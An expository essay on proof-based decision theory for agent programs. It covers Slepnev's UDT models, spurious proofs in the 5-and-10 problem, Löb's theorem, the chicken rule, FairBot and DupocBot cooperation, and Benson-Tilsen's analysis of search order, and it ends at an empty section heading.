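In Newcomb's problem, the program would take both boxes if it proved "if the agent returns 2, the world returns 10,000,000". A commenter on Slepnev's post explained why the program can't prove this if Peano arithmetic is consistent.

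Suppose PA proved both that taking both boxes (returning 2) yields 1,000 and that it yields 2,000. The world program can't return both numbers, so PA would also prove that the agent doesn't return 2. PA would then prove every conditional that begins "if the agent returns 2", including the one that gives a value of 10,000,000. The agent program would find that theorem and return 2, because 10,000,000 is more than 1,000,000. PA can follow any finished run of a program step by step, so it would also prove that the agent returns 2, contradicting its earlier theorem.

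The winning action can't have two provable values either. If it did, PA would prove that the agent doesn't return 1 and, by following the run, also prove that it does. So if PA is consistent, each action has at most one provable value. The two easy theorems give one value for each action, so there are no others, and the agent returns 1.

A reader of Nesov's post objected that deriving two values for an action is ordinary proof by contradiction, showing that the agent doesn't take the action. Nesov agreed, but pointed out that the program could then prove any value for that action, which would break the algorithm. If PA is consistent, it can't prove early in the search that the agent won't take an action, because the program would respond to the proof by taking the action. The chicken rule, which Nesov also mentions, explicitly instructs the program to respond this way.

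The argument works only if the search limit leaves room for a few more lines after PA proves that the agent doesn't return 2, because the program needs those lines to reach the theorem with 10,000,000. Otherwise the program won't react to the proof. Will Sawin, another commenter on Nesov's post, allowed an exception for proofs at the very limit.

The search must also reach the sensible theorems. If it finds only a spurious conditional about an action, the program may reject the action for that reason, which makes the conditional true. Slepnev's follow-up, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), criticizes the limit on proof length as an arbitrary number that one can't derive from the world program. UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal, which Slepnev's programs make precise. But without the limit, a program that stops at the first proof it finds may act on a spurious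 conditional before it reaches the sensible one.

The argument also fails for a program that evaluates another program's actions. Soares and Fallenstein describe a later version of Slepnev's program that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it returns the first action that PA proves would lead to it. They apply it to another program, whose only instruction is to return "Low". The outcomes of "High", "Med" and "Low" are worth 3, 2 and 1.

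PA easily proves that this other program doesn't return "Med", and therefore also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is worth 3". If the search checks "Med" before "High", it names "Med" as the best action. This verdict doesn't affect the other program, which still returns "Low", so no contradiction arises. But a program that evaluates its own actions returns the action it names. If it named "Med" because PA had proved that it doesn't return "Med", PA would have proved something false. Slepnev had already warned that an agent that uses his method to reason about another agent "will fail miserably".

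### What the onlooker can prove and the program can't

The programmer can work out what her program will do before she runs it. She accepts that PA is consistent and sees that both easy theorems have short proofs. The program will find no others, by the argument about single values, so it will return 1 and the world program will return 1,000,000. She therefore has a justified optimality belief about the program's action before its decision procedure has run, though she had to compare the two actions herself to reach it.

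One reader of Slepnev's post wondered why the program couldn't reason in the same way. It could prove the two easy theorems, show that there are no others, and conclude that it won't return 2. It could then prove that returning 2 yields any value at all, and the scheme would fail. The reader later realized that the program can show there are no other theorems only by assuming that PA is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA can't prove this. The program therefore can't conclude in this way that it won't return 2.

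Adding the axiom "PA is consistent" to the program's theory doesn't help. The program then searches for proofs in the stronger theory, so it would have to prove that this theory is consistent to show that it will find no other theorems.

PA can prove that the program returns 1 by following its entire run, but the run includes checking every proof up to the limit, so this proof is much too long for the program to find. Sawin explained why there can't be a much shorter one. If the program proved early on that it returns 1, it would also prove that it doesn't return 2. A few lines later it would have a proof that returning 2 yields 10,000,000, and it would return 2. So if a program proves mid-search which action it will take, it doesn't take that action.

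This limitation doesn't hurt the program in Newcomb's problem, because the program needs to find the two theorems and compare their numbers but doesn't need to prove that it has found them all. The limitation matters more when one program has to predict another of the same kind.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. If two copies of Slepnev's program play each other, each can prove that they will make the same choice, and so that cooperating is better. A commenter tried to extend this result to players with slightly different payoffs. His argument needed each program to prove that any such program will cooperate if it proves "if I cooperate, I get 5" and "if I defect, I get 2".

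That is true, but neither program can prove it. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the search won't also find "if I defect, I get 42". The proposed proof of cooperation therefore fails, although an onlooker who trusts PA can see that the search will find no such theorem.

### The choice rule as an axiom

If the programmer knows that her program takes the action with the highest value, it seems natural to tell the program so. A commenter on Slepnev's post did this by rewriting the model as three axioms. Let A be the agent's action and W the number that the world returns:

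- **Actions:** A = 1 or A = 2.
- **Payoffs:** either A = 1 and W = 1,000,000, or A = 2 and W = 1,000.
- **Choice rule:** for any actions a₁ and a₂ and any numbers w₁ and w₂, if (A = a₁ → W = w₁) and (A = a₂ → W = w₂) and w₁ > w₂, then A ≠ a₂.

At first the axioms seem to work. The payoffs give "A = 1 → W = 1,000,000" and "A = 2 → W = 1,000". The choice rule then gives A ≠ 2. Only two actions are possible, so A = 1, and the agent takes one box. The commenter concluded that the system never leads to a contradiction.

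Nesov replied that it does, and the derivation needs only a few more lines:

1. The axioms have given A ≠ 2.
2. So "A = 2 → W = 2,000,000" is true, because its antecedent is false.
3. The payoffs give "A = 1 → W = 1,000,000".
4. Since 2,000,000 is more than 1,000,000, the choice rule gives A ≠ 1.
5. But the axioms have also given A = 1.

The axioms are inconsistent, so an agent that reasons from them can justify any action. To justify a different choice, the spurious conditional must have a payoff greater than the million. Nesov first used a conditional with W = 0, but the commenter pointed out that this only confirms the original choice, and Nesov then changed the value to a billion.

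Nesov concluded from this that, in general, the theory in which an agent works out its arguments shouldn't also contain the rules for turning those arguments into actions. An outside observer may assume the choice rule to check whether the agent is choosing well, but the agent shouldn't be able to use it as a premise.

The commenter didn't see why an agent couldn't know that it maximizes utility. Nesov answered that it can know this, but can't use that knowledge to work out how the outcome depends on its decision. The agent shouldn't know its decision until it has worked out that dependence. He didn't think this was much of a handicap, since the decision depends on what the agent finds. Levi made a similar demand of human deliberators, but Nesov's purpose is to stop the agent from proving arbitrary claims about the actions it rejects.

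The choice rule as the commenter wrote it is also false of every agent in this problem. If an agent sensibly takes one box and gets $1,000,000, then "A = 2 → W = 2,000,000" is true of it because it doesn't take both. The rule then implies that it doesn't take one box, but it does. If it had taken both boxes, a similar conditional about taking one box would have refuted the rule.

So even the programmer can't assume this version. She knows that her program takes the action with the highest number among the conditionals its search *proves*. "A = 2 → W = 2,000,000" is true, but the search doesn't prove it, so it doesn't affect the choice. Nesov's conclusion holds if the rule we assume from outside is about proofs.

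The commenter tried two repairs. In one, the choice rule's conclusions are about a separate symbol, FinalA, which stands for the agent's actual decision. The rule then gives "FinalA ≠ 2", which doesn't make any conditional about A vacuous. But the payoffs still depend on A, and the commenter couldn't see why they should depend on anything except the actual decision. Adding "A = FinalA" would bring the contradiction back.

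His other repair was to state the payoffs for every possible agent, so that any agent that takes one box receives $1,000,000 and any agent that takes both receives $1,000. The agent then finds which possible agent receives the most and makes the same choice. The commenter found no contradiction here. Some possible agents do take both boxes, so the statement about them isn't vacuous. Schwarz similarly suggested that an agent suppose itself to be the kind of agent who takes the option.

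Nesov's objection to the original payoff axiom also applies to this version, because it too states outright how the payoff depends on the decision. In Slepnev's model, the agent program has only the world program's source code, and most of its work is discovering that dependence. The commenter defended the original axiom as the recorded result of a long chain of earlier reasoning. That is a reasonable use of an axiom, but it means that the important part of the decision happened before the axioms were introduced.

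### What the program can read in its own code

The agent program can read its own source code, so it has access to the choice rule in some form. Nesov calls a theorem that states the values of both actions a "moral argument", because it calls for an action. A reader, Nisan, took this to mean that the agent has an axiom from which it deduces "the agent returns 1" once it has such a theorem. Nesov answered that it needs no such axiom, because the program is written to return 1 at that point. Nisan replied that he had been wrong to think that proving things about the agent and deciding what to do could be the same thing.

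From its code, the program can prove that it returns 1 if its search proves that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and proves no higher number for any action. This is the choice rule in terms of proofs, and unlike the commenter's axiom, it is true. But the program can't predict its action from this statement alone. It would also have to prove that its search finds the theorem about returning 1 and finds nothing higher. PA can confirm that a particular proof exists by checking it, but to show that no proof of a higher number exists, the program would have to assume that PA is consistent or go through all the proofs up to the limit.

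Nesov suggested a different rule for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The program cooperates as soon as it has proved a value for each action and the value for cooperating is higher. To predict such a program, one needs to know that a certain proof exists and that no contrary proof comes before it. Nesov noted that only finitely many shorter proofs need to be checked. When a commenter worried that the program couldn't prove its own rule was safe, Nesov replied that "the agent doesn't need to write its own algorithm, we are writing it". The programmer can justify the rule from outside, and the program only has to follow it.

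A rule that makes the program act on a proof can create a different problem, because the action may make the proved statement true even if nobody has compared the actions.

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a rewrite only after proving that switching to the new code now has higher expected utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search. Continuing to search could turn up other rewrites, so the proof implicitly compares this rewrite with all of those. The machine therefore has to prove that a rewrite is the best choice and can't infer this from its own reliability. Schmidhuber's theorem that every such rewrite is optimal assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, and he makes that assumption from outside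 the machine, as Slepnev's programmer does. But the machine evaluates its options without material conditionals. A single bit in its memory determines whether it switches, and it compares the utility of its state with that bit set to 1 and with the bit set to 0, even if the bit's actual value is already fixed. Proving that it won't switch would therefore not make every claim about switching true. Because it requires a proof, the machine has to pass up any improvement it can't prove to be one, however good it is.

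## A program that proves five dollars is better than ten

In the 5-and-10 problem, a program that acts on a proof can take the wrong bill and make the proof's conclusion true by taking it. Demski and Garrabrant show how with two short programs. The world program returns 5 if the agent program returns 5, and 10 if the agent program returns 10. The agent program has three steps:

1. It spends a long but limited time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent returns 5, the world returns x, and if the agent returns 10, the world returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
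2. If it finds a proof of a sentence in which x is greater than y, it returns 5.
3. Otherwise, it returns 10.

Each program can refer to its own code and to the other's. The "if" is the material conditional, and we can take PA as the theory in which the agent program looks for proofs. The program takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is worth more. If the search is long enough, the program finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though the design looks cautious and one would expect the search to fail.

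### How the proof works

Let S be the sentence "if the agent returns 5, the world returns 5, and if the agent returns 10, the world returns 0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof within the search limit.
2. The agent program then finds a proof of a sentence in which x is greater than y, so it returns 5.
3. The world program therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of S true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of S has a false antecedent and is also true.
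5. So if S is provable, S is true. This reasoning relies only on the code of the two programs, so PA can carry it out, and PA proves "□S → S".
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
7. The agent program's search succeeds, and it returns 5.

Every step is valid, and S is true. Unlike Nesov's money-optimizer, this program doesn't assume that its own judgment is good. Demski and Garrabrant call its proof a spurious proof, because the program can prove that the $10 has a low value only because it takes the $5. (Ordinary Löb's theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof of S, so the last step needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.)

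A spurious proof has to be right about the action the program takes and can be absurd only about the other action. Suppose the program proved that taking the $5 yields 10 and taking the $10 yields 0. The program would return 5 and the world would also return 5, so PA would have proved something false.

The program can also prove the correct values, 5 for the $5 and 10 for the $10, by reading the world program. Slepnev's program from 2010 couldn't prove two different values for one action, but Demski and Garrabrant's program can, because it only reacts to proofs that favour the $5. It proves both that the $10 yields 10 and that it yields 0, and takes the $5 without any contradiction.

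This program chooses worse when it searches longer for proofs. With a very short search it finds no proof and takes the $10, but with a long enough search it takes the $5. Uncertainty about the world may not help either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can have the same problem within that 95%. If it assigns no value to either option in the remaining 5%, it will value the $5 at $4.75 and the $10 at $0.

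### A prediction in place of a comparison

For these programs, S is equivalent to "the agent returns 5", although it looks like a comparison of the two bills. S is true if the agent returns 5 and false if the agent returns 10, in which case the world returns 10 rather than 0. An online post, *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, therefore reduces the program's rule to "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5".

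The post makes the mistake easier to see with a choice between drinking coffee, worth 1, and dying, worth −100. An agent decides to die if it can prove that it will die, and otherwise to drink the coffee. A proof that it will die would lead it to die, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The agent therefore dies, even though a proof that it will do something isn't a reason to do it.

*ai cooperation in practice*, another online post, removes the values altogether. It describes a program that searches for a proof that it returns 1. The program returns 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if the search fails. With a long enough search, it returns 1, although neither number is better than the other.

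The belief that taking the $5 is optimal in Demski and Garrabrant's example is worthless for the same reason. If we replaced the $10 bill with $1,000 and allowed y to equal 1,000 as well, the program would still prove that taking the $1,000 yields nothing and would still take the $5.

### Whether an opposite proof could come first

The proof assumes that the program will return 5 if S has a proof within the search limit. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the search might first reach a proof that the $10 is worth more. The program would then stop and take the $10, even if S had a proof further on. To rule this out, the program would have to prove that no such proof comes first. It could do so if it could prove that no provable sentence has a shorter disproof, but it can't.

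This objection doesn't apply to Demski and Garrabrant's program, which returns 5 if its search finds any proof that favours the $5, even if it also finds an opposite proof. According to the post, which also covers this reading, the result is then less interesting because the programmer has forced the program to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 the default. If the programmer made the $5 the default and had the program act only on proofs that favour the $10, it would take the $10.

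A different program acts on the first comparison it proves, whichever bill that favours. Suppose it first finds the simple proof that the $5 yields 5 and the $10 yields 10. It then takes the $10, which makes S false, so a sound theory contains no proof of S of any length. If the program proves S first, it takes the $5, and S is true. The order of the search therefore affects which sentences about the program are true, as well as how fast it runs.

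Slepnev, writing as Cousin it, describes a simple case in *AI cooperation in practice*. A program searches all proofs up to some length for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 if the search succeeds. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then for 3, and it returns 0 if all three searches fail. Slepnev believes that it returns 1. No proof about 2 or 3 can interrupt the search for a proof about 1, so the Löb argument works for 1. If the programmer had listed 3 first, the same argument would have worked for 3.

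### A valid proof from a bad source

Slepnev published a different example in 2012, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. Here the agent program has no bias towards the worse action, but another program supplies its proof. The example has three programs:

- **The world program** returns 5 if the agent program returns 1, and otherwise returns 10.
- **The agent program** receives a proof and checks it. If it is a valid proof that some action yields u and that not taking this action yields at most u, the agent returns that action. Otherwise it tries to solve the problem in its own way.
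- **The proof-finder**, Q, searches for a proof and gives it to the agent.

The proof must describe what the agent will do when it receives that same proof. A proof can't be long enough to contain itself, so Slepnev has it refer to the output of Q instead.

Let X be the sentence "if the agent returns 1, the world returns 5, and if the agent doesn't return 1, the world returns at most 5". Q searches through all possible proofs until it finds one of X. If X is provable, Q will find a proof, and the agent will confirm that it is valid and return 1. The world will then return 5, so the first half of X will be true, and the second half will be true because its antecedent is false. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so X is provable by Löb's theorem. Ordinary Löb's theorem is enough because Q doesn't limit the length of the proofs it searches. The agent therefore returns 1 and gets 5 when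 it could have had 10.

The agent program checks the proof correctly. It would also have acted on a proof that favoured the better action, but Q never searched for one. Slepnev concludes that it isn't enough for a proof-finder to return only valid proofs, because valid proofs can lead the agent to choose arbitrary actions. The agent can verify a proof that an action is best without ever comparing that action with the others.

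### Why the bad proof can be the shorter one

Slepnev designed Q to mislead the agent, but a proof-finder can also mislead it by accident. Suppose the world program has to run a long calculation before it returns 10. A proof that the action leading to 10 is better has to establish the result of that calculation. If the calculation takes a million steps and has no shortcut, the proof may need about a million lines. The spurious proof in favour of returning 1 doesn't get much longer, because the world program never runs the calculation if the agent returns 1.

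To save time, a programmer might have the proof-finder start with actions likely to have short proofs. It would then look for a proof of X first, and the agent would return 1.

In a variation, the long calculation ends with the world program returning 0 instead of 10. Returning 1 is now the better action, and the agent may choose it because of the spurious proof. Its belief that this action is best is then correct by luck, since it would have believed the same thing if the calculation had ended in 10.

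Demski and Garrabrant make a similar claim about a program that looks for short proofs first instead of considering the actions in turn. In the simple world with two bills, it finds the correct comparison and takes the $10. However, they expect the shortest proof to be spurious if we replace the world program with one that behaves identically but is harder to predict.

This claim is harder to establish than Slepnev's because the objection about opposite proofs applies to such a program. To show that a proof of S would lead the program to take the $5, one must also show that no opposite proof comes first. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains why a proof that a search fails may have to be long. It describes a program that must either cooperate or defect. The program searches for a proof, at most k symbols long,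 that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

If the search found a proof that the program defects, the program would cooperate, and a sound theory would have proved something false. The search therefore fails, and the program defects. No proof of at most k symbols can show that it defects, because the search would have found that proof. So proving that a search has failed can take a longer proof than any the search covered. The Löb argument for Demski and Garrabrant's program therefore doesn't simply carry over to a program that looks for short proofs first, though this doesn't show that such a program is safe.

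### Comparing with a fallback

Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the danger to the comparison itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described an agent that takes an action only after proving that the action would achieve a fixed goal, such as a utility of at least 7. With the two bills, this agent can prove that the $10 yields at least 7 and take it. A spurious proof can't lead it to take the $5, because the agent would first have to prove that the $5 yields at least 7. It would then take the $5 and get less than 7, so the proof's conclusion would be false.

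This agent is safe because it acts only on a conditional about the action it takes, and taking that action makes the antecedent true. But it no longer believes that its action is optimal. If its goal were a utility of at least 3, it could take either bill without any belief about which was better.

Fallenstein argues that the problem can arise even for realistic agents, which can seldom prove that an action is the best one available. It arises for an agent that has a fallback action and abandons it only for an action that it can prove is better. Once the agent abandons the fallback, every conditional about the fallback is true, including the one that made it look bad. Demski and Garrabrant's program is an agent of this kind, with the $10 as its fallback. Keeping to a default unless something else is provably better sounds prudent, so the rule is less artificial than the objection about search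 order suggests.

### FairBot

The same mechanism can also help a program. Suppose two programs that can read each other's code play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. Levine notes that being able to read each other's code makes the programs transparent to each other in a way that people can't be.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies the program FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

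FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, and both programs get 2. This isn't obvious, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so both cooperating and both defecting seem consistent. But PA can prove from FairBot's code that if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with its copy, then FairBot does cooperate with its copy. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that FairBot cooperates with its copy. Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the first proof.

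The result doesn't require the two programs to be identical. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first":

1. From the two programs' code, PA proves "□A → B" and "□B → A".
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. So PA proves "□(A and B) → (A and B)".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

This argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for some pairs that search for proofs in different formal systems. An older program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if its opponent's code is an exact copy of its own, so a trivial difference in the code would make two CliqueBots defect against each other.

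### Proofs of limited length

FairBot, as defined, can use proofs of any length. A program that always finishes must limit the length of the proofs it searches, and the proof that Löb's theorem guarantees might exceed that limit. Critch (2016) solved this problem with a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Duclaux and colleagues prove this version for a specific formal system, PA with two extra symbols for cooperating and defecting, and measure a proof's length by counting its symbols.

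Let φ(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose the system proves that, for every k above some number, φ(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. The bounded form of Löb's theorem then implies that φ(k) has such a proof for every k above some threshold.

DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with a limit on proof length. With limit k, it cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it. Against a copy of itself, it seems to need a proof that it will find a proof that it will find a proof, and so on. No proof of at most k symbols could contain this whole series, so one might expect both copies to defect.

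To apply the theorem, let φ(k) be "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". If φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so φ(k) is true. The system can prove this implication for every k from DupocBot's code. By the theorem, DupocBot therefore finds a proof of φ(k) for every large enough k, and both copies cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues show that this threshold for k exists but don't calculate it.

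The proof can be short because it only has to refer to the search, not carry it out. To refer to the search, it must write out the search's limit, k. In binary, a limit of a million takes just 20 digits, although the number of possible proofs within that limit is astronomical.

Löb's argument also requires the system to verify, in a short enough proof, that a given proof exists. Critch assumed that the length of this verification grows in proportion to the length of the given proof. Duclaux and colleagues show that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. That bound is still enough, because the argument verifies only proofs whose length depends on a power of the logarithm of k, and when k is large, even the sixteenth power of such a length is far below k.

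Bounded Löb's theorem also completes the proof about the two bills. Let φ(k) be S for an agent program with search limit k. When k is above some threshold, the program finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

Unlike Slepnev's program from 2010, DupocBot and the program that takes the $5 make a choice when they find a proof that they will make it. Someone who knows their code can therefore prove what they will do without running their searches. Duclaux and colleagues prove DupocBot's behaviour this way because running its search would be impractical.

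### The same proof with a worse result

DupocBot's proof shows that both copies cooperate, but not that cooperating is good. CupodBot, a program that reverses DupocBot's rule, illustrates this. It cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it.

| Program | When it finds a proof | Otherwise | Result against its copy | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
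| DupocBot | Cooperates | Defects | Both cooperate | 2 |
| CupodBot | Defects | Cooperates | Both defect | 0 |

Unlike DupocBot, CupodBot cooperates by default, but it defects if it proves that its copy defects. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, such a proof exists whenever k is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues show that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length. This swap turns DupocBot's proof of cooperation into CupodBot's proof of defection. The payoffs appear in neither proof, so neither is a reason to think that the outcome is better than the alternative.

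A person choosing which program to submit can justify her choice by comparing payoffs, which DupocBot never does. If her opponent submits DupocBot, she gets 2 by submitting DupocBot as well. No other program would earn her more, because she could get 3 only if her program defected while DupocBot cooperated, and DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Because DupocBot doesn't compare payoffs, it gets less than it could against a program that always cooperates. It can prove that this opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 2, when it could have defected and got 3.

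Duclaux and colleagues also analyze a program that makes a mistake much like taking the $5. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". With a large enough limit, it defects against every opponent, although earlier work by Critch and others had stated that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. If the conditional has a proof, DIMCID defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the conditional is true. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, the conditional therefore has a proof, whatever the opponent does. DupocBot can't prove that DIMCID will cooperate, so it defects as well, and DIMCID gets 0.

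The program CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects. When it cooperates because of this proof, it makes the antecedent true, so its opponent cooperates too. DIMCID defects because of a conditional about what happens if it cooperates. Defecting makes the antecedent false, so the conditional gives it no information about what its opponent does.

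## Programs that act against any proof of their own choice

Demski and Garrabrant's program takes the $5 because it can prove that it won't take the $10. The chicken rule blocks such proofs. Before the program compares any actions, it checks whether it can prove that it won't take one of them. If it can, it takes that action at once. The rule is named after the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Nesov worked out the rule in 2011, and in a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* he states it as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

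The rule tells a program to take an action merely because there is a proof that it won't. A program with a sound theory never has to follow this perverse-sounding rule. If the theory proved that the program won't take the $10, the program would take it, and the theory would have proved something false, which a sound theory can't do.

### A program that consults an oracle

Slepnev built the rule into a new agent program. To remove the arbitrary limit on proof length, he gave the agent program and the world program a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop, which no ordinary program can do. The agent program uses the oracle only to find out whether PA proves a given sentence, by checking whether a search through all possible proofs for that sentence would ever stop.

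One reader suspected circularity, since a halting oracle can't answer questions about programs that call it. Slepnev replied that the program the oracle is asked about only searches for proofs and never calls the oracle, although the statements it tries to prove are about programs that do. He thought PA needed to assume only that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

The agent program has three steps:

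1. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent takes that action.
2. For each action, the agent finds a number u such that PA proves "if the agent takes this action, the world returns u". If it can't find one for every action, it gives up.
3. It takes the action with the highest number.

With the two bills, PA proves from the world program's code alone that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 10. Suppose PA also proved that taking the $10 yields 0. The world program can't return both 10 and 0, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would then take the $10 at step 1, which would make what PA proved false. So if PA is sound, each bill has exactly one provable value, and the agent takes the $10.

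Slepnev's program prevents a spurious proof from making its own conclusion true. When Demski and Garrabrant's program finds a proof that the $10 is worthless, it takes the $5, so the conclusion holds. Given the same proof, Slepnev's program takes the $10, which makes the conclusion false.

Once the agent has taken the $10, "if the agent takes the $5, the world returns a million" is still a true material conditional. The rule only ensures that PA doesn't prove it. Slepnev therefore claims only that his agent is optimal relative to its formal system: if PA proves a value for every action, the agent takes the action with the highest one. In many worlds PA doesn't do this, and the agent gives up. Slepnev had no good solution for games between players with different programs or different payoffs.

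### Soundness and consistency

Slepnev first wrote that a proof against an action would make the agent's theory inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that it would only make the theory unsound. Whether it also makes the theory inconsistent depends on the order in which the agent checks its actions.

Suppose the agent checks the $5 first. If its theory proved that the agent doesn't take the $5, it could also prove that this proof exists and that the agent responds by taking the $5, so the theory would be inconsistent. The same argument doesn't work for the $10, because the agent responds to a proof that it doesn't take the $10 only if it hasn't already found one about the $5. To show that the agent takes the $10, the theory would have to prove that there is no proof about the $5. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so this would amount to proving its own consistency, which a consistent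 theory of this kind can't do.

A consistent theory can still mislead the agent. Take the theory formed by adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA, which is consistent if PA is. This theory proves its own inconsistency, so it proves that it contains a proof that the agent doesn't take the first bill it checks. Because the agent's code makes it take a bill when there is such a proof, the theory also proves that the agent takes the first bill and therefore doesn't take the second. The agent finds the proof that it doesn't take the second bill and so takes that bill, whatever the two bills are worth.

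### A choice that the agent can't prove

PA can't prove that Slepnev's agent takes the $10, because such a proof would also show that the agent doesn't take the $5, and the agent would respond by taking the $5. As with his program from 2010, an onlooker who trusts PA can still predict the choice. She can even prove her prediction in standard set theory, which can prove that PA is sound.

A reader of Slepnev's post thought this was a contradiction. He argued that if a theory could prove what the agent does, the agent would do something else, so the proof that it chooses well must come from an unsound theory. He wrongly assumed that the agent searches for proofs in the same theory the onlooker uses. If the agent searched set theory instead of PA, it would still choose well, but the onlooker would need to assume that set theory is sound, which set theory can't prove.

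Another reader suggested a gentler rule, under which the agent ignores any action that PA proves it won't take and chooses the best of the rest. Nesov objected that if PA proved that the agent takes the $5, that would be the only action left, and the agent would take it without any reason to think it better. He called this fatalist decision-making, because the agent asks what the laws of nature determine it will do, when it should ask what to do. Levi worried that a deliberator who was sure of choosing rationally would have no inferior options left to reject. Under the gentler rule, an agent could also lose its best option, if PA proved that it wouldn't take it.

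### An agent that knows its own search order

The chicken rule is drastic, and a milder remedy might seem to be enough. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) looked for the exact conditions under which an agent that searches for proofs goes wrong without the rule.

Benson-Tilsen traces the danger to what the agent can prove about its own search. If an agent records the first value it can prove for each bill, a proof that the $10 yields nothing does harm only if the agent finds it before a proof of any other value for the $10. The Löb argument for taking the $5 therefore needs information about the search order. Otherwise the same argument would show that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. He says an agent with this information has "too much self-knowledge".

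His agent has no chicken rule. For each action, it has a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order that can be expressed in PA. It goes down each list, using an oracle to check whether PA proves that the action yields each payoff, and records the first one that PA proves. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff and breaks ties by a fixed rule. The world's payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, and PA proves the true payoff of every action.

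For each action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first payoff on that action's list. It records the true payoff if that is the only one PA proves. If PA also proves another payoff, it proves that the agent doesn't take the action. PA then proves every payoff for that action, so the agent records the first one on the list.

Benson-Tilsen proves that these numbers always determine a single action, and gives a method for finding it. For the two bills, and leaving ties aside, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the payoff at the top of the $10 bill's list is lower than $5 and also lower than the payoff at the top of the $5 bill's list. Three possible orders give these results:

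| Top of the list for the $5 | Top of the list for the $10 | Recorded for the $5 | Recorded for the $10 | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $5 | $0 | The $5 |
| $0 | $10 | $0 | $10 | The $10 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $5 | $10 | The $10 |

When the agent starts with $0 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill, PA can prove that if PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, the agent will record $0 for that bill, prefer the $5, and so not take the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. When the agent starts with $0 for the $5 bill and $10 for the $10 bill, PA proves by the same argument that the agent doesn't take the $5. The agent then correctly takes the $10, but its value for the $5 bill is spurious.

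Starting both lists at $1,000 removes the problem. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take one of the bills, the agent would record $1,000 for that bill and then take it. This can't happen if PA is sound, so the agent records both true values. Starting with an absurdly high value thus has the same effect as the chicken rule.

Benson-Tilsen concludes that only this order, in which each list begins with a payoff at least as high as any possible, guarantees the best action in every world of this kind. If the list for one action starts lower, another action may have a payoff above that starting figure. The agent can then convince itself not to take the first action, which may be worth far more than either figure.

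That argument assumes that a higher payoff is always possible. If there are two actions and the only possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, an agent can start the first action's list at 10 and the second's at 5, break ties in favour of the second action, and always get the most it can. So "the only way" is slightly too strong for some small problems. The result also covers only agents that value their actions by proving conditionals about themselves. An agent that evaluates its actions differently may not need the rule.

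Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because an agent that follows it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He doesn't know whether an agent able to edit its code would keep the rule or delete it. The rule is also hard to adapt to an agent that uses probabilities. Such an agent could take any action to which it assigns probability zero, the counterpart of a proof that it won't take the action. But in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, developed by Paul Christiano and others, this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal, a number above zero but smaller than every positive ordinary fraction. Learning agents more often get a similar effect by occasionally acting at random. Benson-Tilsen hopes for a theory of reasoners that don't automatically believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

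### Proving something that goes with the choice

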